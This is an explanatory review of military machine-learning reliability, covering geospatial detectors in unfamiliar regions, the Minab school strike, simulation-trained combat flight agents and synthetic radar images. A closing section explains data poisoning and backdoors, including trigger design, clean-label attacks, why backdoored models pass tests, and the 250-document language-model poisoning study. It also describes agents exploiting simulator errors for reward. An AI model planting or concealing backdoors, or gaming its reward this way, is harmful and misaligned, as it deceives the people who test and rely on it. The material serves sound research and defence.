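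Koh and colleagues tried a training method that gives extra weight to the groups of images a model handles worst, but it did not help. The model's score in its worst region was 30.8%. Reweighting can't add what is missing from the training images, such as a clinic built in 2015.

Since then, developers have turned to geospatial foundation models. They pre-train these on very large collections of satellite images, mostly without labels, for instance by hiding parts of an image and having the model fill them in. A user then fine-tunes the model by training it a little further on a small labelled set for a particular task. Developers hope that a model pre-trained on images from the whole world will work in a new region.

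The results so far are mixed. *PANGAEA* (Marsocci and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these models on different tasks and found that they did not consistently beat ordinary networks trained from scratch for each task. *GeoCrossBench* (Tamazyan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on data from new sensors. When a satellite shared none of the wavelength bands used in fine-tuning, every model's score fell by a factor of two to four. Even adding bands to those used in fine-tuning lowered scores by 5% to 25% on average. On familiar bands, the best models made for satellite images did no better than DINOv3, a general-purpose image model from Meta.

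*GeoCrossBench* also offers some support for local fine-tuning. Retraining only a model's last layer, with labelled examples from all the bands, gave fairly consistent scores across satellites. The features the model had already learned were apparently still useful, and it needed a modest number of labels from the new sensor.

These figures don't show how well a foundation model would perform in a country or season for which it has no labels. Pre-training may have taught the model what the landscape looks like, but unlabelled images of a town can't teach it that the walled compound there is a school. A very large pre-training dataset also makes a fair test harder to build, because testers have to find a place that was not in it.

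New data from the right place can help a great deal. In the forest experiment, R² was about zero when the model had no training squares within 100 kilometres and 0.50 when it had neighbouring ones. But the benefit was local, which suggests spreading a small collection budget over many places instead of photographing one thoroughly.

### Marking where a model has no support

Developers can mark on the map where nobody should rely on a model, as an alternative to making it work everywhere. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2021) proposed a method for this, called the area of applicability. It compares each new place with the training data on the variables the model uses, such as rainfall, and ignores distance on the ground.

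The method first puts all the variables on a common scale and gives more weight to those on which the model relies most. For each new place it finds the most similar training example and measures how far apart the two are. It then divides by the average distance between training examples:

dissimilarity = distance to the nearest training example / average distance between training examples

To set the cut-off, the method calculates the same dissimilarity for each training example, comparing it only with examples from other parts of the training data. The cut-off is the largest value, excluding extreme cases.

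Suppose a model uses soil moisture and slope, which matter equally, to estimate whether ground will carry a tank. After scaling, its four training sites lie at (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1), with moisture first. The average distance between two sites is 2.28. A location's dissimilarity is its distance from the nearest training site divided by this average. Each training site is 2 from its nearest neighbour, so the limit for using the model is 2 / 2.28 = 0.88. A valley with average moisture and slope lies at (0, 0), which is 1.41 from the nearest site. Its dissimilarity is 0.62, so the model may be used there. A flat marsh at (4, −1) is 3 from the nearest site, and its dissimilarity of 1.32 is over the limit. The model will still produce an answer for the marsh, but the map should show that area in grey.

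Inside the area of applicability, users can expect roughly the error that the developers measured in testing. If the developers tested with a random split, they underestimated the error, and the area of applicability doesn't correct for this. The method also can't detect differences in anything the model doesn't measure. For example, if a model uses only moisture and slope, the method can't distinguish a site with landmines from one without them when both have the same moisture and slope.

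The method is harder to apply to image detectors. Comparing two satellite images pixel by pixel is nearly meaningless, because shifting one by a few metres changes almost every pixel. Engineers can instead compare the internal features the network computes, but if the network ignores a difference between two places, it will compute similar features for both, and the map will show no warning where one is most needed.

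### The school in Minab

Accurate geospatial data can become outdated before anyone uses them. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), though other counts are higher.

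The school building had once been part of the Iranian military base next door. Defense One (2026) reports that, according to the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, a fence had separated it from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, but American target records never reflected the change. Kaine (2026), a US senator, asked the defense secretary in a July 2026 letter why the school had stayed on the target list. He cited public reporting that an analyst had questioned the entry as early as 2019, and wrote that the military nevertheless kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target.

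The reports attribute this mistake to an old entry in a database that people maintained, not to machine learning. None of them describes an image-recognition model mistaking the school for a barracks. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who said that the site would have come from a list the military had built up over decades, and that analysts had overlooked a new wall and a separate entrance visible in satellite images.

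It is less clear whether machine learning helped pass the mistake on. Bloomberg's sources in the internal review later said that the Maven Smart System, the planning software that grew out of Project Maven, used the old record and recommended the school as a target for the first day. They also said that some staff trusted the system's recommendations too much. EconoTimes, which relays their account, adds that Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike. The sources' account is compatible with the earlier one, which concerns where the error arose rather than how it was passed on. But Maven combines databases, image recognition and language models, and the published accounts don't establish which of these produced the recommendation. The Pentagon had not published its own findings by late October.

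The speed of targeting probably made things worse. US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, about 460 a day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If software cuts the work on a target list from hours to minutes, as Bloomberg's sources said, people also lose the time in which they might have noticed a playground, unless commanders deliberately preserve it.

An old record like this could also harm a model's training. Developers short of labels might well take them from a military database of known sites. Every recent image of the school would then enter the training data labelled as a military building, and the model would learn to identify similar buildings as military. A test set labelled from the same database would count those detections as correct.

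Software could also help to find such errors. Albergotti suggests that a program comparing old and new images could have flagged the changes at Minab, and The Decoder describes a proposal for automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps. Both ideas seem sensible, and checking against a public map takes little effort. But they would also create a lot of work for people, who would have to re-examine 550 of 5,500 targets if one site in ten showed some change. According to CNN's sources, as relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the Pentagon's target-development software already contained alerts to re-verify the old intelligence, and officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency".

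## Can a machine trained in simulation be relied on in the real world?

A model trained on satellite images at least starts from records of real places, but an agent trained in a simulator gets no practice with anything engineers left out of the simulator's equations.

Armed forces accept training in simulation because learning by trial and error takes far more practice than real aircraft can provide. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes agents that trained for hours on billions of simulated missions. A real jet flying one-minute missions day and night would need about 1,900 years to complete a billion. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) adds that data from real flights are scarce, costly and, in defence, often classified.

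### AlphaDogfight and what its simulator left out

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams had entered agents for simulated close-range combat between two F-16 fighters. Falco, an agent from a small company called Heron Systems, won and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", 5–0.

The agents practised mainly against other agents. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe how their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University trained the strongest of the practice opponents it gave the teams. A new agent fought stored copies of its predecessors, mostly the more skilled ones. Once it won often enough, the laboratory stored a copy of it too and continued training. Heron used a similar league of 102 agents, and Falco fought billions of dogfights in about five weeks.

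Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* lists several ways the contest was simpler than combat. Falco received the exact position and movement of both aircraft, with no sensor noise. Instead of firing a gun, an agent did damage by keeping its opponent inside a cone 3,000 feet long and one degree wide. At 3,000 feet, an error of 30 feet in the opponent's position shifts the aim by 0.57 degrees, enough to put a centred target outside the cone. Falco's aim, which the commentators called superhuman, therefore depended on information that no real sensor supplies.

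The simulated aircraft was an unclassified, open-source model of the F-16. Small errors in such a model matter when the agent has to aim at an opponent. If a simulated jet turns at 20 degrees a second and the real one at 19, then after ten seconds the real jet points 10 degrees away from where the agent learned to expect it. Delay has a similar effect. At 500 miles per hour an aircraft travels 22 metres in a tenth of a second, so an agent that practised with instant responses will give its commands too late.

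The opponent is harder to simulate than any of this. Engineers can measure how a wing behaves, but they can't measure enemy pilots in the same way, and pilots change their tactics when they see what works. Banger changed his within ten minutes. In the fifth fight he dived towards the minimum permitted altitude, because Heron's earlier agents had dropped below it in almost half of defensive situations. Heron had corrected the fault by then, and Falco won, but an enemy air force would have much longer to look for another weakness.

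DeMay and colleagues conclude that agents could surpass human experts. That is a fair conclusion for this simulator, even from five fights against one pilot, because an evenly matched opponent would lose all five only about 3% of the time. The fights are much weaker evidence about how agents would perform in real aircraft.

### How an agent comes to exploit an error

Training reinforces whatever scores well, including bad tactics that look good because of a mistake in the simulator. Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 manoeuvres, each of which really saves the aircraft 60% of the time. The simulator's estimates of these success rates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The manoeuvre that looks best will then have an estimated success rate of about 76%, only because the simulator overestimates it the most. A longer search would find a larger overestimate,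 so more training can widen the gap between the score and the real performance.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) shows that the difference between a policy's value in the simulator and its value in the real world equals the sum of the simulator's errors at each step along the policy's own path, with later steps counting for less. Errors in situations the agent never reaches do no harm, but training steers the agent towards situations where the simulator overstates how well it will do. A simulator that matches ordinary flights almost perfectly can therefore still train an agent badly if it is wrong about violent turns at low speed and the agent learns that they earn high rewards in simulation.

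Leaving a rule out of a simulator has much the same effect as getting an equation wrong. Air force training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to shoot from nearly head-on, but the AlphaDogfight simulator had no such rules, and the aircraft routinely broke both limits. Banger was used to obeying them and said the agent would exploit his reluctance to break them. In DARPA's later simulations, agents consistently beat human pilots, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, nothing in those simulations discouraged the agents from overloading the airframe. The developers added a rule against overloading before anyone flew.

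Developers sometimes make the problem worse with extra rewards for intermediate steps, such as getting behind the opponent. DeMay and colleagues warn that these often encourage behaviour nobody intended. They preferred to start their agents on easier versions of the fight and raise the difficulty gradually. (An attacker could also plant an error in a simulator on purpose, but honest mistakes are enough to cause all the trouble described here.)

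### How small errors add up

A result called the simulation lemma limits how much damage errors in a simulator can do. It describes the world by transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state after the agent takes an action. At each step the agent receives a reward *r* between 0 and 1, and its return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, the largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

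Suppose the simulator's rewards are right, but its transition probabilities are slightly wrong. Let ε be the largest error for any state and action, measured as L1 distance: the absolute differences between the true and simulated probabilities, added up over all possible next states. If V is a policy's expected return in the real world and V̂ its expected return in the simulator, then

|V − V̂| ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

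With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.0001) = 49.5. An error of one hundredth per step can remove about half of the possible return.

An L1 distance of 0.01 means that half a percent of the probability is on the wrong next states, because the sum counts this probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus. Ending up in a wrong state can lose at most all 100 points, so the average loss per step is at most about half a point. With this discount, an endless future counts as much as 100 full steps, which gives the figure of 50 points.

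Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this reasoning is too pessimistic, because it lets the same thing go wrong repeatedly. An aircraft that has crashed can't crash again. They prove a lower limit,

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

which comes to 33.1 in the same case. No general limit can be lower, since some cases reach it. Imagine a simulated aircraft that collects one point at every step forever, while the real one also has a 0.5% chance of crashing at each step. The simulated return is 100 and the real one 66.9. If the agent gives ten commands a second, as Falco did, the real aircraft has a 39% chance of crashing within ten seconds.

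That figure compares one policy's performance in simulation and in the real world. A buyer also wants to know how far the trained agent falls short of the best possible agent. Lobel and Parr point out that this loss can be up to twice as large, or 66 points here, because the simulator may overrate the policy that training selects and also underrate the best one.

The lemma is no more useful for certifying a weapon than the theorem about detectors in new surroundings, because someone would have to know ε for every situation, including everything an enemy might do. L1 distance can also be as large for a small error as for a big one. If a simulator with no randomness puts the aircraft one metre from where it would really be, the distance is 2, its maximum, and even the tighter formula allows a loss of 99 points out of 100.

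The bound still helps show why long tasks are risky. When γ is 0.9, only about the next ten steps matter. By the original formula, an error of 0.01 can then reduce the return by at most 4.5% of the maximum possible, compared with almost 50% when γ is 0.99. Other things being equal, a skill such as dodging a single missile should therefore transfer to a real aircraft better than a plan for a whole mission.

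### Narrowing the gap

In domain randomisation, developers randomly vary simulator properties such as the aircraft's weight, the wind or the control delay during training. The agent learns the policy that performs best on average across these versions. James Wang, a flight test engineer, told Aerospace America that the hope is that real-world conditions will fall within the range the agent has practised in.

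Suppose a late turn evades a missile 90% of the time if the controls respond after 0.1 seconds, but only 40% of the time if they take 0.3 seconds. An early turn works 75% of the time with either delay. An agent that trains only with the short delay will learn to turn late. If the simulator uses both delays equally often, the late turn averages 65%, so the agent learns to turn early. This raises its success rate from 40% to 75% if the real delay is long, but lowers it from 90% to 75% if the delay is short. Developers also have to choose what to vary and how widely. For example, varying the weight of a simulated missile won't prepare an agent for an enemy who fires one missile to provoke a turn and a second to exploit it.

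A more detailed simulator removes errors instead of training the agent to tolerate them, but it runs more slowly. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), a paper on simulated radar images, describes the same trade-off between speed, computing resources and physical realism. A common compromise is to train many agents in a crude, fast simulator and pass only the best to more accurate ones. This saves much computing, but it may discard an agent that would have done well only in the accurate simulator. A better model of one's own jet also doesn't improve the model of the enemy's missile, whose makers keep its performance secret.

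The most direct remedy is to fly the agent, record where the aircraft behaves differently from the simulation, and correct the simulation, the agent or both. Lockheed Martin's engineers recreated their agents' flights in the simulator and could then test and install an update within hours. Engineers can use flight data to correct errors that nobody anticipated, which the other methods can't do. But flights are few and cover only what is safe to try, and after every correction the aircraft carries an agent that hasn't flown before.

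### The ACE flights

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme put agents in control of a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force rebuilt for experiments. Safety pilots on board can switch the agent off. According to Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*, agents from ACE and an Air Force research programme controlled the X-62A on 12 flights in December 2022. The opponents and weapons were still simulated. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), programme manager Ryan Hefron reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without saying what they were.

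In September 2023 the agents flew against a human pilot in a real F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and that the safety pilots never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights. This is good evidence that a machine trained in simulation can control a fighter safely under supervision, even in a dogfight, which is much harder than level flight.

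Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* (2025), an account by one of the companies involved, admits that simulation did not match flight exactly. On early flights, the agent was too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot. The test pilots suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance, the engineers built it into the training, and precision and safety improved. Shield AI has a stronger interest in reporting that the fix worked than in inventing the fault.

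Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reported that officials withheld the results for national security reasons, so how well the agents fought is not publicly known. Shield AI mentions kill rates above 90% in attack and death rates below 10% in defence, but these were the standards an agent had to meet before it flew, not the results of the flights. The fights also had safety limits that a war would not have, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet.

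It is also a little unclear what "the agent" refers to, since several teams supplied agents and kept revising them. Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Such revision is sensible in an experiment, but it means that the clean safety record belongs to a series of programs that engineers repaired between flights, not to one finished product.

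### Have Remy

In 2025, the Air Force Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin tested the step from simulation to flight more deliberately in a project called Have Remy, in which agents had to evade a surface-to-air missile. Aerospace America reports that Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and trained them in simplified, randomised simulations. The best moved up to medium- and then high-fidelity simulators, where students sat in the cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they would later experience in the air.

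At least five agents flew on the X-62A in about six flights that autumn. The crew took off, picked an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. The run ended when the agent dodged the missile, the missile hit, or the aircraft exceeded a safety limit. The agents mostly did what a pilot might do, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving, but some manoeuvres were unfamiliar. To turn left, one agent banked right and pushed instead of banking left and pulling. This produced negative g, which made the crew float out of their seats, and Wang called the flight "extremely nauseating".

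The participants agreed that the agents had carried their skills over from simulation, and Lockheed Martin calls the transfer "robust", based on more than 100 test points. Neither Aerospace America nor Lockheed Martin says how closely the flights matched the simulations or how often the agents escaped. The escape rate would mean little by itself, because some scenarios were impossible to survive, but a comparison of simulated and flown paths would be valuable. Without one, the claim rests on the judgement of people who worked on the project. It is probably right within its limits, because an agent that had learned badly wrong aerodynamics would probably not have got through so many tests at the edge of what the aircraft was allowed to do.

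The text of Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) makes clear that the missile existed only in software, though the title does not. The flights therefore tested whether an agent could fly the real jet as it had flown the simulated one, but could not test whether the manoeuvres would defeat a real missile. If the missile model loses track of its target too easily in simulation, it will do the same when the jet is real. The backward turn may be a good idea that no instructor ever taught, or it may work only because of a mistake in the missile model, and no number of flights against the same model can show which.

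Several other parts of the problem were missing. The agent received a simulated warning, so no sensor had to detect a launch. Nobody on the ground was studying its habits to time a second shot. Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles* puts the hardest turns at just under 6 g, the test aircraft's limit, whereas an ordinary F-16 can pull 9 g. The Aviationist points out that pilots also use flares, chaff and jamming to evade missiles, in addition to manoeuvring.

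Later flights have removed some of these simplifications. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that in April 2026 agents on the X-62A intercepted airborne targets using live data from an infrared sensor. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, counts 27 intercepts in eight flights. The agents therefore had to handle real sensor noise, though intercepting a target is easier than fighting it. In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet. But DARPA's programme manager, James Valpiani, who had led the Test Pilot School during the 2023 dogfights, said that "many hard questions remain" about how such agents would perform in war.

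### Synthetic images of targets

Developers of target recognition systems use simulators for the same reason as developers of flying agents, and face the same problem. A vehicle's radar image changes with the viewing angle, the position of its turret and even a removable fuel tank, so no army can collect real images of every enemy vehicle in every state. An army can compute synthetic images from a 3D model, but the computation simplifies how radar waves bounce.

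*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) describes networks trained only on simulated radar images and tested on real ones from MSTAR, a public collection. For each of ten vehicles, the researchers took one ready-made 3D model from the internet and used two simulators to produce images of it from every side, at half-degree steps. MOCEM identifies the shapes that usually dominate a radar echo, such as two plates meeting at a right angle, and calculates their reflections by formula. Salsa traces large numbers of individual rays as they bounce off the vehicle. The researchers also applied domain randomisation, varying the background, sensor noise, sharpness and vehicle position, and sometimes deleting the brightest points.

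| Simulator that produced the training images | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|
| MOCEM | 80.6% |
| Salsa | 86.4% |
| Both | 87.9% |

The choice of simulator made a difference of almost six points, although both simulators used the same 3D models and similar approximations of the physics. The researchers note that people can hardly tell the simulated images from real ones. How realistic the images look is therefore a poor guide for a buyer judging a simulator.

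Combining the simulators helped a little, presumably because their errors differ. Developers of flying agents could similarly use a second, independently built simulator as an inexpensive check on manoeuvres such as the backward turn. A manoeuvre that depends on a mistake in one missile model should fail against another model with different mistakes.

In many of the remaining errors, the combined network confused two similar Soviet-designed tanks, the T-72 and the T-62. It recognised 76% of T-72s and mistook 20% for T-62s. If the two count as one class, it was right about 92% of the time, which may be enough for someone who only needs to know that the vehicle is a tank.

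Accuracy in the earlier studies that Camus and colleagues summarise ranges from 55% to almost 95%. One of the results near 95% came from a dataset whose makers had carefully matched the simulated vehicles to the real ones in the test. In slightly less favourable conditions, accuracy with the same techniques fell to 66%. An army will rarely know an enemy's vehicles that well, so the 88% from unmatched vehicle models is the more useful figure. Camus and colleagues also report similar results, without publishing the numbers, on real images of different vehicles taken with a different radar. The team that did the training had never seen these images, so it is less likely to have tuned its method to the test. Camus and colleagues don't give a score for the same network trained on real images. Some of the 12% error may therefore come from viewing angles that are nearly impossible for any model,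 and it is unclear how much comes from the simulation.

All these figures come from radar images, so they are weak evidence about synthetic photographs, where colour and texture matter more. They also come from a test in which every vehicle belonged to one of the ten known types. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025) points out that nobody knows in advance which objects will be present in a live environment. A classifier that can only choose among ten types will label any other object, such as a tractor, as one of them.

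Camus and colleagues think that scarce real images are better used to adjust the simulator and check the finished model than to train it. The case for checking seems stronger, because without real images nobody would have known that one simulator was six points better than the other.

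## How does data poisoning work, and how much poisoned data does it take?

Unlike the failures described so far, data poisoning is deliberate. An attacker may want to make the model less accurate in general, make it fail on one chosen case, or plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present.

### What an attacker can aim for

The easiest way to lower a model's overall accuracy is to give some training examples wrong labels. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared this with a backdoor on 8,000 pictures of handwritten digits. In one set of trials they gave randomly chosen pictures a random wrong label. In the other they added a small white square to some pictures and labelled all of these "0". With 20% of the pictures altered, three simple kinds of classifier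 gave these results:

| Classifier | Accuracy, clean training data | Accuracy, wrong labels | Accuracy, backdoor | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 79.1% | 82.9% | 99.6% |
| Random forest | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 100% |

The accuracy figures are for test pictures without the square. Backdoor success is the share of nonzero digits that the classifier labeled "0" after the square was added.

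Wrong labels lowered accuracy by up to 7 percentage points, which a developer would probably notice and investigate. The backdoor lowered it by about one point at most and worked almost every time. Digits are an easy case, though, because the images are tiny and the square is always in the same corner.

A poisoning attack on one chosen case might aim to make the model classify a particular warship as a freighter. The attacker has to know in advance roughly what the input image will look like. A backdoor is the greater worry in war because an enemy can decide years later which vehicle to put the trigger on.

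### False labels and clean labels

In false-label (or dirty-label) poisoning, the attacker changes an image's label, for example from "tank" to "truck". Anyone who looks at the image and its label can see the mistake. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker leaves the label correct and changes the pixels in ways that people are unlikely to notice. Liezenga and colleagues, who studied military detectors, consider clean-label poisoning more realistic because the attacker needs access only to the images.

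Clean-label poisoning is possible because a network compares pictures by the internal features it computes, and these can change a lot even when the picture looks the same to a person. An altered picture of a truck may have nearly the same features as a particular picture of a tank. A network trained to label the altered picture a truck may then label the tank a truck too.

A backdoor is harder to plant when the altered pictures keep their correct labels, which is called a clean-label attack. If a picture labeled "truck" shows a truck, the model can learn to recognize the truck without relying on the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports success rates of 48% and 2% for two clean-label attacks that altered 10% of the pictures in the target class. The researchers raised the share to 50% so that the attacks would be strong enough to be worth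 defending against.

### A training problem inside another

The attacker can't set the model's parameters directly. The only way to influence them is through the data, and the defender's training does the rest. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, write an attack on one chosen picture as two nested problems:

choose P to minimise L(f(x\*, w\*), y\*)

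where w\* minimises Σ L(f(xᵢ, w), yᵢ) over all the training data, including P

P is the set of poisoned examples, x\* is the attacker's target picture, y\* is the wrong answer the attacker wants for it, and L is the loss, as before. The lower line is ordinary training by a defender who doesn't know about P. The upper line is the attacker's goal, which is to find the P that makes this training produce the answer y\* for x\*.

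Solving this exactly is impractical. The attacker would have to retrain the whole model to find out how changing one pixel affects the final answer, and there are millions of pixels to try. Published attacks therefore use approximations, such as assuming that most of the network stays fixed. The attacker also has to guess how the defender will train the model. Attacks prepared on a stand-in model lose much of their effect on the real one.

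Xu and colleagues gave their attacker major advantages, including knowledge of the clean data, the type of network and the exact picture to attack. They used CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The attacker could make imperceptible changes to 500 of these photographs (1%) but could not change the labels. The researchers took 100 test pictures of aircraft and tried to make the model misclassify each one as each of the nine other classes, with eight attempts at each of these 900 tasks.

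The attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average, but success varied widely between tasks. In 59% of the tasks every attempt worked, while in 17% fewer than four in ten did. The researchers could partly predict which pictures would be hard to attack. If a clean model classified a picture correctly throughout training, the success rate fell as low as 47% for some of the wrong classes, compared with 94% for pictures that the clean model classified inconsistently.

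So these attacks are less dependable than the average suggests, and they work best where the model is already unsure. For a military classifier, that probably means pairs such as the T-72 and T-62, which models confuse even without poisoning. Even 79% overstates how well the attack would work in war, because an enemy doesn't know exactly which picture a drone will take. But a defender can find the vulnerable pictures in advance without running any attacks, because predicting which ones are vulnerable only requires training on clean data.

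### Why a backdoored model passes its tests

A backdoor is a shortcut that somebody has planted in the training data. Suppose a training set has 10,000 images, of which 100 show tanks with a certain painted symbol and the false label "truck". A model that ignores the symbol will be penalised for getting those 100 labels wrong, while one that treats the symbol as the mark of a truck can match all 10,000 labels. None of the genuine images contains the symbol, so learning it causes no errors on them, and training favours the model with the backdoor.

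If the test images come from a clean source, none of them contains the symbol, so the backdoored model and the clean model get the same score. The result is more misleading if the developers set aside part of the poisoned collection for testing, as they commonly do. About 1% of the test images then show a tank with the symbol and the label "truck". The test counts "truck" as the correct answer for these images, so the backdoored model can score 100% and the clean model only 99%.

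Poisoned examples pull the model slightly away from what it would have learned from clean data, but they barely reduce its accuracy. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives this effect exactly for a model with a single artificial neuron and two classes. The poison moves the boundary between the classes a little, so one class gains about as many correct answers as the other loses. The remaining loss of accuracy is proportional to the square of the poisoning rate, so an attacker who poisons a tenth as many examples reduces the loss that could reveal the attack to about a hundredth.

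In the same analysis, an attacker who uses fewer poisoned examples needs a more conspicuous trigger. In a linear model, the required trigger strength scales as π^(−1/2), where π is the poisoning rate, so with a hundredth as many poisoned examples the trigger must be ten times as strong. In a model that learns its own features, as modern networks do, the strength scales as π^(−1/4), so the same reduction requires a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. Seddik and Seddik found the same kind of gap in small networks trained on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. Their formulas come from a very simple model and won't give the right number for a real detector, but they are a good reason not to trust safety estimates based on linear models.

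### TNO's test on military vehicles

When Liezenga and colleagues at TNO tried to plant a backdoor in a detector of military vehicles, the attack required a lot of poisoned data and was not very effective, although in theory a little should be enough.

Their small MilCivVeh dataset has 2,438 marked objects, each a civilian car, military truck or military tank. They trained two ready-made detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, further on this dataset for 30 passes through the data. The attack was a version of BadDet, a published method for attacking object detectors. It puts a colourful, slightly transparent patch in the corner of an image and changes the labels in that image to "military truck". If the attack works, the patch will later make the detector label other vehicles as military trucks.

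The researchers varied the patch from 10 to 50 pixels wide and altered 20%, 30% or 40% of the training images (only 30% and 40% for YOLOv3). They tested each detector on clean images and on images that all had the patch. For clean images, they report the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most objects of each class and rarely names the wrong class. The table shows the range across the nine patch sizes.

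| Detector | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | F1 on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | none | – | 94.2% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3–28.9% | 77.4–86.0% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0–52.2% | 62.0–75.1% |
| YOLOv10 | none | – | 94.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9–92.2% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9–86.1% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 64.6–76.7% |

With 20% of the images poisoned, the attack worked at most one time in ten. The highest success rate, 52.2%, came from YOLOv3 with 40% of the images poisoned and the largest patch. In that case the detector's F1 score on clean images fell from 94.2% to 71.5%, so its developers would almost certainly have noticed that something was wrong.

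Even the 52% probably overstates the patch's effect, because the detectors also mistook many vehicles for trucks in images without the patch, often as frequently as in images with it. If a detector mistakes half of all tanks for trucks with or without the patch, the attack success rate is 50% even though the patch has no effect. A fair measure would subtract the error rate without the patch from the rate with it, but Liezenga and colleagues give no figures for the errors in unpatched images.

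The results for patch size support the same conclusion. Success didn't rise steadily with size, although a bigger patch should be easier to learn. For YOLOv10 at the 30% rate, the smallest patch did best, by 15 points. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that the wrong labels, more than the patch, seem to have caused the errors. So they had mostly carried out an attack on overall accuracy, using a method meant to plant a backdoor.

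An enemy gains little from a patch that makes no difference, though a detector that mistakes tanks for trucks is still a poor detector. The researchers call poisoning attacks on object detectors underdeveloped "in its current form". They add several reasons for caution about their own result. The dataset is small, the vehicles in it are rather large, and most of the pictures were taken from the ground. They also inserted the patches digitally, whereas an enemy in the field would have to paint or attach them. (The other half of the study is about finding the altered images, which its method did fairly well.)

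### 250 documents

A month later, a much larger experiment produced what looks like the opposite result. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used about 250 poisoned documents to plant backdoors in language models. The team included researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

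The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (pieces of words) of training text per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest size. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that ratio. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. This gave 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents. The researchers ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

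The attack had a modest aim, which was to make the model write gibberish after a certain phrase. The measure was perplexity, which is high when each next token is hard to predict. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity after the phrase had risen by over 200 by the end of training in models of every size tested, while text without the phrase stayed normal. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents.

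The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The models still acquired the backdoor after training on a similar number of poisoned documents, however much clean text came in between.

Gibberish is easy to measure, but an operator would notice it at once, unlike a false report that reads well. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as bypassing safety rules, which earlier research had found harder to implant. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. In a separate experiment of theirs, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

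### Number or share?

TNO's attack mostly failed with 20% of the data poisoned, while the attack on language models worked with 0.00016%, a share 125,000 times smaller. But the two attacks used nearly the same number of poisoned examples. MilCivVeh has 1,456 images in total, so 20% of its training images is at most 291.

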